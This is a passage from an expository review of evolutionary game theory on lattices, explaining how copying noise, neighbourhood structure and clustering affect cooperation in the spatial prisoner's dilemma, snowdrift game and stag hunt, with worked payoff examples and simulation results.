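Near the lower threshold nearly everyone cooperates, and the few defectors form small gangs that move around the lattice. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b. Each of its neighbours earns 4, from three cooperating neighbours and itself, so one of them soon copies the defector. Each of the two defectors now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, while the cooperators beside them still earn 4. If b is below 4/3, one of the two soon switches back. If the original defector switches, the gang has moved by one cell. Gangs that collide can merge, and a chance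 mistake can split a gang or wipe it out. Below the threshold, gangs vanish faster than they split.

Near the upper threshold, cooperators instead survive in scattered colonies surrounded by defectors. Each colony keeps moving and changing size and shape, and it may disappear, divide or merge with another.

Szabó and Tőke also ran an eight-neighbour version, again with self-interaction. The value of b at which cooperators died out was below 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. Nowak and May's chaotic window on that grid is much higher, between 9/5 and 2. Szabó and Tőke attribute this difference to cooperators no longer being able to advance along straight borders once players switch one at a time and at random, which agrees with Huberman and Glance's objection for that window.

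### The same game without self-interaction

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, dropped self-interaction and mapped the upper threshold over a wide range of K on the four-neighbour grid. The threshold is highest near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 both as K goes to 0 and as K grows without limit. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, put this peak threshold at 1.078. Cooperators therefore die out at any noise level once a defector's payoff against a cooperator is more than about 8% above the reward for mutual cooperation.

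The lower threshold falls below 1, outside the prisoner's dilemma, to a minimum of 0.940, and also returns to 1 at both extremes of K. On a plot of b against K, the two strategies coexist in a thin, lens-shaped region around b = 1, with only cooperators at lower b and only defectors at higher b.

| Grid or lattice | Copying noise K | Cooperators take over below | Cooperators die out above |
|---|---|---|---|
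| Four neighbours, with self-interaction | 0.5 | b = 1.2687 | b = 1.6644 |
| Four neighbours, without | 0.4 | b = 0.9520 | b = 1.0728 |
| Four neighbours, without, at the peak | about 0.32 | | b = 1.078 |
| Four neighbours, without | towards 0 | b = 1 | b = 1 |

Self-interaction accounts for the large gap between the 1998 thresholds and the later ones. It gives each cooperator an extra payoff of 1, which is large on a four-neighbour grid. If two adjacent cooperators are surrounded by defectors, each defector beside them touches only one cooperator and earns b. With self-interaction, each cooperator earns 2 and does better than those defectors for any b below 2. Without it, each cooperator earns 1 and does worse for any b above 1.

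Defectors inside cooperative territory also gain from the change. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 4 with self-interaction and at most 3 without. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3b. It is sure to out-earn every cooperator beside it only if b is above 4/3 with self-interaction, or above 1 without.

### Why some noise helps

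The share of cooperators can rise and then fall as copying becomes less accurate. At b = 1.03, according to Szabó and Fáth, cooperators survive only when K is between 0.0841 and 1.151.

The payoffs suggest why. Suppose b = 1.05, there is no self-interaction, and a line of defectors one cell wide extends into a region of cooperators. The defector at the end of the line has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.15. The cooperators around it earn 3, only 0.15 less, so the line grows at its tip. A defector in the middle of the line has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2.10, so it loses to the cooperators on either side by 0.90.

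| Copying noise K | Cooperator copies the defector at the tip | Defector at the tip copies a cooperator | Defector in the middle copies a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.52 |

At K = 0.02, even the small payoff margin decides almost every comparison. Cooperators can cut the line of defectors into pieces, but they can hardly ever remove a tip, so every piece starts growing again. At K = 0.3, the small margin, which favours defectors, has little effect, while the large margin, which favours cooperators, still decides 95% of comparisons. At K = 10, neither margin has much effect.

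Something similar happens when a colony begins to expand. A defector that becomes a cooperator at the colony's edge may have only one cooperating neighbour, and then it earns 1. Its defecting neighbours earn at least b, so without noise none of them will copy it. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, attribute the benefit of noise to this step. With noise, a defector occasionally copies such a newcomer even though the newcomer earns less, and the colony gains a new branch.

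Noise in the payoffs can have a similar effect to noise in the copying rule. Szabó and Fáth describe a simulation by Matjaž Perc in which K was very low but the payoffs fluctuated at random. The share of cooperators again peaked at a moderate level of fluctuation. Physicists compare this with resonance effects in other systems, where a moderate amount of random disturbance produces the strongest response.

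At very high noise, the grid no longer helps cooperators. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) derives this for a game in which players pay into shared pots. When K is large, the copying probability is approximately one half plus a small correction proportional to the payoff difference divided by 4K. The game is then almost the voter model, in which players copy random neighbours regardless of payoff, but the correction slowly moves the population towards one strategy. Cooperators and defectors no longer coexist, and cooperators win only if a player gets back more from their own contribution than they put in.

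### Overlapping triangles

The collapse at zero noise depends on how the neighbours are connected. Szabó and colleagues compared the square grid with the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners. Players on the kagome lattice also have four neighbours, but each player belongs to two triangles. There the upper threshold is 3/2 at zero noise and falls steadily towards 1 as K rises.

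Vukov and colleagues explain the value 3/2 by following one triangle of cooperators in a field of defectors:

1. Each cooperator in the triangle earns 2. Each defector in an adjoining triangle touches one cooperator and earns b, so one of these defectors soon copies its cooperating neighbour.
2. This newcomer earns only 1 and will soon return to defection. But the cooperator it copied now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.
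3. The other defector in the newcomer's triangle touches two cooperators and earns 2b. If b is below 3/2, it earns less than 3 and is likely to copy the same cooperator before the newcomer gives up.
4. The second triangle is now complete. Its members support each other, and the process can repeat at their other corners.

The spread stops at a defector that sits between two branches of the colony, because that defector earns from both. Loops in the lattice create many such places. Vukov and colleagues therefore also built a random network of triangles joined at their corners, with few longer loops. At low noise, this network supported more cooperation than any other four-neighbour structure they compared.

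Having many triangles is not enough for cooperation to survive at zero noise. Szabó and colleagues tested a lattice made of groups of four players, all linked to each other, with a single link from each player to another group. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, higher than the kagome lattice's 1/3, yet its threshold is nearly the same as the square grid's and drops to 1 at zero noise. Cooperators can fill a group, but no triangles link it to other groups. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives at zero noise only where overlapping triangles form a connected path across the lattice. The eight-neighbour grid meets this condition, but the four-neighbour grid does not.

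Flores, Amaral and colleagues' *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) found the same division in a game where each player receives a share of a pot filled by itself and its neighbours. At K = 0.001, for a range of payoffs, cooperators died out on the four-neighbour grid, but on the eight-neighbour grid and the triangular lattice their clusters kept growing even as lines of defectors cut into them.

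Triangles matter less when there is more noise. Vukov and colleagues also linked each player to four random others, which leaves almost no triangles or short loops. The threshold on this network peaks near K = 0.37, and above K ≈ 0.4 it is higher than on the square grid, the kagome lattice or the random network of triangles. Because this network has no geography, the result weakens the common explanation that grids support cooperation by letting cooperators gather in compact colonies. Fixed neighbours seem to be what helps cooperators, and the grid's loops partly hinder them.

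### Letting the noise level evolve

So far K has been the same for everyone. Szolnoki and colleagues gave each player its own K and let players copy a neighbour's K by the same rule as its strategy, but in a separate decision. On a square grid at b = 1.05, the simulation started with five values of K, and only one remained after about 1,000 steps. It was slightly lower than the K that produces the most cooperators when everyone shares it, even though the copying rule favoured neighbours who earned more, whether or not they cooperated.

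On the kagome lattice, the result depends on the players' initial noise level K. At b = 1.1, populations that started with K below 0.038 evolved towards zero noise, and those that started above it towards K = 0.212. For b above about 1.185, the higher end point disappears and the noise always falls to the lowest available value.

This selection works only while both strategies are present. If cooperators die out early, every player earns 0 and copies a neighbour with probability 1/2, so the K that survives is random.

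### Continuous transitions and directed percolation

Water's density jumps when it boils, but a heated magnet loses its magnetism smoothly. Physicists call the smooth kind of change a continuous phase transition. Cooperators on the square grid die out in this way. As b approaches the upper threshold b_cr, their share follows

ρ ∝ (b_cr − b)^β, with β ≈ 0.58

Because β is less than 1, the share of cooperators falls more and more steeply as it nears the threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold reduces the share by only a third, so a sizeable population of cooperators can be very close to extinction.

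Many systems that have little else in common share the same exponent β, and physicists group them into universality classes. The class here is directed percolation, named after models of liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction, which represents time. Its best-known member is the contact process, which Theodore Harris proposed in 1974 as a simple model of an epidemic. Infected cells infect their neighbours at one rate and recover at another. If the infection spreads too slowly, it dies out and cannot restart by itself.

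Cooperation spreads among defectors like an infection. It passes between neighbours, can be lost locally and cannot reappear once it has died out everywhere. Gangs of defectors near the lower threshold behave the same way, so the game has two transitions of the same type. Szabó and Tőke measured β as 0.56 at the upper threshold for K = 0.1. For K = 0.5 they found 0.62 at the lower threshold and 0.59 at the upper one. All three values are consistent with 0.58 within their margins of error. At the lower threshold for K = 0.1 they saw no clear power law. They suspected that at low noise the rates at which gangs move, split and vanish depend too sharply on b for a power law to show.

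According to Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, a model should belong to the directed percolation class if it has one quantity that measures the surviving strategy, a single stable absorbing state and only short-range interactions, with no special symmetry, conserved quantity or fixed irregularities in the lattice. A grid of copiers has two absorbing states, but in their model full cooperation is unstable whenever b is above 1, so only full defection is stable.

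They tested this on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 cells a side, holding b at 1.1 and varying S. One test started with a single cooperator in a field of defectors and recorded how often any cooperators were left after t steps. At the threshold this probability should fall as t to the power −0.45, so about 35% of the surviving runs should remain after each tenfold increase in time. The measured exponent was −0.44, from 460 million runs, and −0.45 in a version where all games had three players. The thresholds were far apart, at S = 0.0375 for the two-player game and S = 0.262 for the three-player game. The details of a game therefore change its threshold, but not the way cooperators die out there.

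The dimension of the grid changes how the share of cooperators falls to zero. Vukov and colleagues found that on a random network without short loops it falls linearly, as simpler theories that ignore spatial distance predict.

### The pair approximation

Simulations show where the thresholds are, but theorists would like to calculate them. The well-mixed equation tracks only ρ and assumes that a cooperator's neighbours are no more likely to cooperate than anyone else. The pair approximation also tracks how often two neighbouring cells are both cooperators, both defectors or one of each. It then builds larger neighbourhoods out of pairs. For three cells in a row, for example, it sets

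p(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≈ p(s₁, s₂) p(s₂, s₃)/p(s₂)

This assumes that, once the middle player's strategy is known, its two neighbours are independent of each other.

One can use these probabilities to write equations for how the pairs change as players copy each other. If 10% of players cooperate and 6% of neighbouring pairs, counted in a fixed direction, are two cooperators, then a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.06/0.10 = 0.6, and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.04/0.90, or 0.044. Where a cooperator and a defector meet, each has three other neighbours, so on average the cooperator earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the defector earns (1 + 3 × 0.044)b = 1.13b. The cooperator earns more if b is below about 1.59. The approximation includes this benefit of clustering, which the well-mixed equation leaves out.

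It overstates that benefit, most severely at low noise. Szabó and colleagues found that its upper threshold goes to 2 as K goes to 0, while the simulated threshold goes to 1. The error comes from how it treats newcomers. When cooperators are very rare, a defector beside one of them almost never touches another, so it earns b, while a cooperator earns a whole number. At zero noise, changing b between 1 and 2 therefore has no effect, because a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours always earns more than the defector and one with a single cooperating neighbour always earns less.

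Here the pair equations settle at a state where about 60% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate. The chance that at least two of its other three neighbours cooperate is then 0.65, so cooperators win most comparisons and spread for any b below 2. In the equations, a new cooperator immediately counts as an average one, with 60% of its neighbours cooperating, but in the simulation it is at the edge of its colony, often with only one cooperating neighbour, and cannot convert anybody.

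Larger clusters gradually correct this. Calculations with blocks of 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 cells reproduce the peak in the threshold and its fall to 1 at both ends of the noise range. At K = 0.4 the 3 × 3 version gives an upper threshold of 1.0661, against 1.0728 in simulations. The 2 × 2 version wrongly predicts that cooperation collapses suddenly rather than gradually. On the kagome lattice, clusters of three cells, which are the lattice's triangles, already give good results for the upper threshold. On the random network without triangles, however, Vukov and colleagues needed clusters of 11 cells to see cooperation disappear at zero noise. No finite cluster reproduces the exponent 0.58, because near a threshold players far apart influence each other.

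### How large a grid and how long a run

That long-range influence also means that simulations need more computation. According to Szabó and Fáth, the correlation length, roughly the distance over which strategies are still related, grows as the distance to the threshold to the power −0.73, and the settling time grows as the same distance to the power −1.3. Moving ten times closer to the threshold makes the correlation length about 5 times longer and the settling time about 20 times longer. Keeping the grid equally large relative to the correlation length takes about 29 times as many cells, so the simulation needs nearly 600 times as much computation.

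On a grid that is too small, cooperators can die out by chance at a value of b where they would survive on a larger grid. If cooperators should hold 1% of the cells, a 40 by 40 grid has about 16 of them, perhaps in a few colonies, which can all soon vanish. A 2,000 by 2,000 grid has about 40,000 cooperators, and their colonies do not all vanish together.

This is why Szabó and colleagues usually used grids of 400 cells a side, and up to 2,000 near the threshold. Szolnoki and colleagues ran grids of 100,000 to a million players for 500,000 to a million steps to let them settle, then averaged over another 100,000 to 200,000 steps. They used larger grids and longer runs close to the thresholds. In their 2007 review, Szabó and Fáth estimated that measuring a share near 1% could take several weeks on a personal computer.

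Villegas and Meloni's results imply that, exactly at the threshold, a grid with side L behaves like an unlimited one for roughly L^1.77 steps. That is about 18,000 steps for L = 256 and 2.4 million for L = 4,096. After that, the measured decline reflects the size of the grid.

The settling time also grows without limit as K goes to 0. Szolnoki and colleagues did not go below K = 0.002 on the kagome lattice, so the statements about zero noise are extrapolations, although the cluster calculations and counting arguments support them.

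Small grids are still useful for some questions. To find which noise level, K, wins when K evolves, Szolnoki and colleagues gave players on a 40 by 40 grid a choice of two nearby values and recorded which one took over, typically in 2,000 runs per case. The value at which neither had the advantage was the same on larger grids.

### When the payoffs respond to cooperation

In all these models b is fixed. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, October 2026), the payoffs depend on the share x of cooperators. If everyone cooperates, players face an ordinary game. If no one does, the environment is so degraded that a cooperator receives what a defector would receive in the ordinary game, and vice versa. At intermediate shares the payoffs are a weighted average of the two games, with weight x on the ordinary one.

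The payoff advantage of cooperating is therefore its ordinary value multiplied by x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more when over half the players cooperate, and cooperating earns more when under half do. A well-mixed population that starts with both strategies present therefore settles at exactly half cooperators, for any payoffs that make the ordinary game a prisoner's dilemma.

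Chen and colleagues also simulated the model on a four-neighbour grid of 100 by 100 cells, using the Fermi rule with K = 0.01. They let it settle for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a defector against a cooperator, who got 1. On the usual scale, this is b = 2 and S = −1. About 35% of players cooperated. When the payoff for mutual defection was 0 instead of 2, which makes the game a snowdrift game, about 18% cooperated.

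They say cooperators survive because the grid lets them cluster. That may be true of the second game, where a well-mixed population that starts with few cooperators ends with none. In the prisoner's dilemma, the feedback prevents extinction even without the grid, and the grid lowered the share of cooperators from 50% to 35%. It is unclear why, since at 35% the rules give a cooperator 0.3 more per game than a defector against either kind of partner, which should raise the share.

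## The snowdrift game and the stag hunt: when the grid helps and when it harms

A grid cannot reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperators die out in a well-mixed population anyway. It can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game, and in the stag hunt it can change whether everyone ends up cooperating or defecting.

Most grid studies of the snowdrift game use one family of payoffs. Suppose getting home is worth 4 to each driver and clearing the road takes 2 units of effort. Two drivers who share the work earn 3 each. If only one shovels, that driver earns 2 and the one who waits in the car earns 4. Dividing these payoffs by 3 gives b = 4/3 and S = 2/3. For any other values of the benefit and the effort, b and S still add up to 2, so S = 2 − b, and b rises from 1 towards 2 as shovelling takes more effort. The share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, S/(S + b −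 1), is then 2 − b, or two thirds in this example.

### Three answers for the snowdrift game

Three studies of this game on an eight-neighbour grid came to different conclusions.

| Study | How players revise their strategy | Cooperators on the grid, compared with a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Killingback and Doebeli, 1996 | best-neighbour copying | more |
| Hauert and Doebeli, 2004 | proportional copying | more at low b, fewer at medium and high b |
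| Sysi-Aho and colleagues, 2005 | best response | fewer at low b, more at high b |

Killingback and Doebeli studied the hawk-dove version, in which the hawks are the defectors, and found fewer hawks on the grid. The same mechanism explains Nowak and May's results. According to Roca and colleagues, the borders of a cluster advance evenly when copying involves no chance. A cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5 + 3S, while the defector opposite earns 3b. If S = 2 − b, the cooperators advance as long as b is below 11/6 (about 1.83), compared with 5/3 when S = 0.

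Hauert and Doebeli's result surprised many researchers because until then grids had seemed to help cooperation. *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* (Fu, Nowak and Hauert, 2010) gives figures for the same game and a similar set-up. Nearly everyone cooperates when b is below 1.1. Between 1.1 and 1.78 the share of cooperators is often more than 0.1 below the well-mixed value, and above 1.78 cooperators die out.

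A lone cooperator among defectors earns 8S, or 8(2 − b), and each defector around it earns b. The cooperator does at least as well when b is at most 16/9, or about 1.78, which sets the upper limit. The limit is the same for starting blocks of cooperators 3, 5 or 15 cells wide, because even a single cooperator can hold out below it.

### Why cooperators form thin branches

Near the point where cooperators die out, they form small, branching clusters in the snowdrift game and compact ones in the prisoner's dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, trace the difference to the snowdrift game's payoffs, which reward a player for doing the opposite of its neighbours. Players who copy don't look for the best reply, but the payoffs still push them towards it.

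Suppose b = 1.6 and S = 0.4, and two cooperators sit side by side in a field of defectors. Each cooperator earns 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8. The six defectors around the two ends touch one cooperator each and earn 1.6, while the four along the sides touch both and earn 3.2. A defector therefore earns 2.2 less than a cooperator if it is at an end, and 0.6 less if it is at a side. Under proportional copying, a defector that compares itself with a cooperator is nearly four times as likely to switch at an end as at a side, so the pair tends to grow lengthwise.

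Once the line is three cells long, a defector beside its middle cell touches all three cooperators and earns 4.8. The middle cooperator earns 4.4 and the other two 3.8, so this defector won't switch, and the middle cooperator may copy it. The line keeps growing at its tips and sometimes breaks in the middle. The fragments survive because even a single cooperator earns 3.2 while each of its neighbours earns 1.6. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator earns less than 0 and soon disappears.

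Large groups of cooperators also end up as thin branches. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial on these games, gives an example that starts with a broad, straight stripe of cooperators. Defectors cannot break into it at first, but cooperators grow out of it in branches, which makes the border irregular. Defectors then enter the stripe and reduce it to a skeleton. Thin branches have a long border for their size, so defectors have many cooperators to exploit.

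Fu and colleagues measured how cooperators cluster using the index 2q − 1, where q is the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours. The index is positive when a cooperator meets more cooperators than defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma it stayed above 0.5, so more than three quarters of a cooperator's neighbours cooperated. Even close to extinction, the clusters contained about 60 cooperators. In the snowdrift game the index turned negative at b ≈ 1.32, and close to extinction most clusters had only one or two cooperators.

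Fu and colleagues call a negative index negative assortment, but the index can be negative even when cooperators do not avoid one another. If 20% of players cooperate and they are scattered at random, most of their neighbours are defectors and the index is −0.6. The index measures how exposed cooperators are to defectors, but it has to be compared with cooperators' overall share of the population to show whether they cluster.

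### Best response in the snowdrift game

In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues changed only how players revise their strategies. They used best response, except that a player who would gain by switching does so only with probability p. With S = 2 − b and n neighbours, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting when fewer than n(2 − b) neighbours cooperate, and a lower one when more do. At b = 1.2 and n = 8 the threshold is 6.4, so a player does better by cooperating if up to six neighbours cooperate and by defecting if seven or eight do.

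The simulations used a 100 by 100 grid and updated the players in random order. The value of p affected only the speed. About 70% of players cooperated at b = 1.2, compared with 80% in a well-mixed population, and about 30% cooperated at b = 1.8, compared with 20%. Cooperators never died out, but their share fell in steps as b rose, because the boundary matters only when it passes a whole number of neighbours.

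The whole numbers also explain why the grid has fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population at low b and more at high b. When b is below 9/8, the boundary is above 7, so a defector is content only if all eight neighbours cooperate, and a cooperator only if at least one neighbour defects. The sparsest arrangement of defectors that meets both conditions has one in the centre of every 3 by 3 block, which makes 8/9 of the players cooperators. The densest has one in every 2 by 2 block, which makes 3/4 of them cooperators. As b approaches 1, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population rises towards 1, but on the grid it cannot exceed 8/9.

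When b is above 15/8, cooperators must instead be isolated and every defector must have at least one cooperating neighbour, so between 1/9 and 1/4 of the players cooperate. As b approaches 2, the well-mixed share of cooperators falls towards 0, but the share on the grid cannot fall below 1/9.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, repeated the simulations of Hauert and Doebeli and of Sysi-Aho and colleagues, and got the same results on the line S = 2 − b. They then simulated best response for all snowdrift games with b between 1 and 2 and S between 0 and 1, and found the same average share of cooperators as in a well-mixed population. The gains and losses in Sysi-Aho's results come from the steps and cancel out over the whole range of games.

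### All four games under the same conditions

Roca and colleagues doubted both the generality of Hauert and Doebeli's result and their explanation for it, that the payoffs of the snowdrift game prevent clusters from growing. Nowak and May's game, with S = 0, lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. If the explanation were right, cooperation should collapse suddenly when S rises above 0. But Roca and colleagues saw no reason for a jump, because the payoffs and the equilibria change smoothly there.

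To settle the matter, they simulated the harmony game, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma together, varying b from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, for 1,681 combinations. For each combination they compared several copying rules on grids with four, six and eight neighbours. As a control for each grid, they used a random network in which every player has the same number of neighbours as on the grid but the links ignore distance. Comparing this network with a well-mixed population shows the effect of having a few fixed partners, and comparing it with the grid shows the effect of the grid's geometry.

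Each of the four games has a cooperation index, which is the average final share of cooperators over all the game's combinations of b and S. In a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperators, the index is 1 for the harmony game and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, everyone cooperates if S is above b − 1, which is true for half of the combinations, so the index is 0.5. In the snowdrift game, the share S/(S + b − 1) also averages 0.5, because swapping the values of S and b − 1 turns a share of, say, 0.7 into 0.3.

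The table compares the eight-neighbour grid with these values, again starting with half the players cooperating. It leaves out the harmony game because nearly everyone cooperates in it anyway.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour copying | clearly more cooperation | clearly more | almost everyone cooperates |
| Proportional copying | practically no change | less | much more |
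| Moran rule | practically no change | little change | somewhat more |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.1 | much like proportional copying | much like proportional copying | much like proportional copying |
| Fermi rule, K = 10 | practically no change | little change | little change |
| Best response | no change | same average, in steps | no change |

The copying rule therefore explains the contradiction between the first two snowdrift studies. Killingback and Doebeli used best-neighbour copying and found more cooperation, while Hauert and Doebeli used proportional copying and found less. When both games use the same rule, the results change smoothly as the payoffs cross from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game. Published accounts differ on a detail of Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 rule. In Doebeli and Hauert's review, the player compares itself with one random neighbour, while in EvoLudo all neighbours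 compete for the cell at once. Roca and colleagues tried both versions and found only small differences.

This is compatible with the account of the branches. Fu and colleagues used a single rule and found that the shape of the clusters depends on the game. Roca and colleagues showed that changing the rule affects how well clusters do within the same game. The two lines of games that Fu and colleagues compared are also far apart, with S above 0.2 in the snowdrift games where cooperators survive and S below 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. Compact clusters could gradually turn into branching ones in between.

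Hauert's earlier survey, *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), concluded instead that the effects of the grid were fairly robust and that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma benefited in a small but important range. Hauert also noticed that results moved closer to the well-mixed ones as copying became more random, and Roca and colleagues confirmed this. The two surveys disagree about the stag hunt. With rules that involve chance, Hauert found that the grid helped cooperators if few players cooperated at the start and harmed them if many did. Roca and colleagues found that it helped whether one third, one half or two thirds of players cooperated at the start. They attribute the difference to Hauert's short runs, since clusters in a stag hunt can take thousands of rounds to fill the grid.

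### Clustering

In most of these games, having few partners matters less than having partners who also play each other. With four neighbours, the grid and the random network gave similar results under both proportional and best-neighbour copying. With six or eight neighbours, the grid had a much stronger effect than the random network.

Roca and colleagues attribute this to clustering, which the four-neighbour grid lacks. On a triangular grid, where each player has six neighbours, 6 of the 15 pairs of neighbours are linked, so the clustering coefficient is 2/5, close to the 3/7 of the eight-neighbour grid. Under proportional copying, the effect of the grids grew as the number of neighbours rose, while the effect of a random network shrank because the network came to resemble a well-mixed population.

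This explains another disagreement, over whether clustering matters. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod concluded in 2001 that random networks support as much cooperation as grids, and that what matters is keeping the same partners. Later studies by Ifti and colleagues and by Tomassini and colleagues concluded that clustering matters. Cohen's group used four-neighbour grids, which have no clustering, while the later studies used eight neighbours.

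Roca and colleagues also rewired about 1% of each grid's links at random. This created shortcuts that put any two players within a few links of each other, but left nearly all the triangles intact. The final shares of cooperators were almost the same as on the original grids, though the population reached them sooner.

The finding is about averages over many games, so it can miss effects that occur only in a small range of payoffs. Doebeli and Hauert report that in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive over a wider range of payoffs on random networks than on grids. The noisy prisoner's dilemma gave a similar result with four neighbours at higher noise. These differences barely affect an index that covers the whole prisoner's dilemma, because most of its games end with no cooperators on either network.

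### How cooperation spreads in a stag hunt

In one example from Roca and colleagues, b = 0.65 and S = −0.65. In a well-mixed population the tipping point is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.35), or 65% cooperators, so a population that starts with half cooperators ends with everyone defecting. On the eight-neighbour grid with proportional copying, the same starting mix leads to everyone cooperating.

With n cooperating neighbours, a cooperator here earns 1.65n − 5.2 and a defector earns 0.65n.

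| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 4.70 | 3.90 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 5.20 |

When half the players start as cooperators, placed at random, a player has four cooperating neighbours on average. Defectors earn more, so cooperators soon become rarer. But about one player in seven starts with at least six cooperating neighbours, and a cooperator there earns more than the defectors around it. These dense patches survive and become the first clusters, while the scattered cooperators disappear.

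Along a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 3.05, while the defector opposite has three and earns 1.95, so only the defector can copy the other's strategy. When one defector switches, the three cooperators it touches each gain a sixth cooperating neighbour, and their earnings rise to 4.70. A defector beside the one that switched now earns 2.60. The gap between its earnings and those of the best-earning cooperator it touches has widened from 1.10 to 2.10, so it becomes more likely to switch too.

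The newcomer earns only −0.25 and may well go back to defecting. But once three defectors side by side have switched, the middle one has five cooperating neighbours and earns 3.05, like any other cooperator on the border. This is possible because the grid is clustered, so a newcomer's neighbours include both the cooperator it copied and that cooperator's two neighbours along the border. On a random network, the newcomer would probably have only the cooperator it copied as a cooperating neighbour, and would then earn −3.55.

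Roca and colleagues offer a more general argument for why the grid has opposite effects in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Suppose the grid raises the share of cooperators in players' neighbourhoods above the overall share. In a stag hunt, cooperation can then spread even when the overall share is below the tipping point, because the local share is above it. In a snowdrift game, the population settles when the local share equals the equilibrium S/(S + b − 1), which leaves the overall share below that equilibrium.

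On a grid each cooperator is a neighbour of exactly eight players, so the local share of cooperators, averaged over all players, always equals the overall share. The argument therefore works only for some players, such as those near clusters, whose local share can be higher. This may be enough, since strategies change only where cooperators and defectors meet, but the argument doesn't show that the players at those borders have a higher local share. The payoff counts for particular clusters are stronger evidence.

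In the stag hunt under best-neighbour copying, cooperators advance along straight borders if 5 + 3S is above 3b, that is, if b − S is below 5/3. Roca and colleagues found that this line separates the games where everyone cooperates from those where everyone defects. With six neighbours, the line is b − S = 2. The starting share of cooperators makes no difference as long as the grid contains one cluster that can grow, such as a 2-by-3 block. If one third of the players cooperate at the start, any given 2-by-3 block has a 1/729 chance of being all cooperators, so a grid of 10,000 cells has about 27 such blocks, counting both orientations. Under proportional copying, the outcome still depends on the starting share, because no single small cluster is sure to grow.

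### Best response in the stag hunt

When half the players cooperate at the start, best response gives the same outcome in a well-mixed population as on every network Roca and colleagues tried. They tested grids, random networks and networks in which a few players have very many links. When one third cooperate at the start, everyone in a well-mixed population ends up cooperating in a quarter of the stag hunt games. On grids with four or six neighbours, this happens in about half of the games, as it does when half the players cooperate at the start. When two thirds cooperate at the start, the grid reduces cooperation by a similar amount compared with a well-mixed population.

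The reason is the corners in the borders. On an eight-neighbour grid, a defector on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and switches if 3 + 5S is above 3b. The cooperator opposite has five cooperating neighbours and switches if 5 + 3S is below 5b. Between these limits, neither player switches. If the border has a step, where one row of cooperators extends a cell further than the next, the defector in the angle of the step has four cooperating and four defecting neighbours, so it switches if S is above b − 1. The step then moves one cell along the border, and when it has passed the whole length, the border has advanced by a row.

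For b = 0.2 and S = −0.6, straight borders are frozen but steps move in the cooperators' favour, since −0.6 is above −0.8. Roca and colleagues show a run in which one third of players cooperated at the start and everyone did at the end. In other runs, the clusters developed sides without usable steps and stopped growing, leaving a permanent mix of strategies. This happened less often on larger grids and would probably not happen on a very large one. With four neighbours, clusters never stopped this way, because diagonal borders move under the same condition as steps.

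On a large grid, then, best response leads to whichever strategy has the higher payoff when half the neighbours cooperate, unless almost all players start with the same strategy. Roca and colleagues suggest that people in an economy probably behave more like best responders than like copiers, so networks may matter less for them than the copying models imply. Their simulations cannot test this guess about people.

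### Does the grid help in the prisoner's dilemma?

According to Roca and colleagues, the grid gives cooperators practically no help in the prisoner's dilemma except under best-neighbour copying. But under the Fermi rule on a four-neighbour grid, cooperators survive at S = 0 up to b = 1.078, at the noise level that favours them most. Fu and colleagues also found that cooperators can survive in the strict prisoner's dilemma, using proportional copying with eight neighbours. On the usual scale, cooperators were in the majority up to about b = 1.11 and S = −0.11, and died out at about b = 1.18 and S = −0.18.

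Both statements hold because they cover different-sized parts of the same map. Roca and colleagues averaged over all games with b between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0. With b sampled in steps of 0.05, only one value above 1 falls in the range up to 1.078. If the border of the cooperative region at Fu and colleagues' limit runs parallel to the line b − S = 5/3, it lies at b − S = 1.35. It then cuts off a triangle with roughly 6% of the prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 22% under best-neighbour copying.

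According to EvoLudo, the range ends early because of irregular borders, which also hurt cooperators when Huberman and Glance updated players one at a time. Here too, a defector beside a player who has just become a cooperator earns 4b, while a cooperator on the border that doesn't touch the new one still earns 5 + 3S. In the games that Fu and colleagues studied, S = 1 − b, so the defector earns more once b is above 8/7, or about 1.14, and can then convert the cooperator. Cooperators die out at a value of b just above this.

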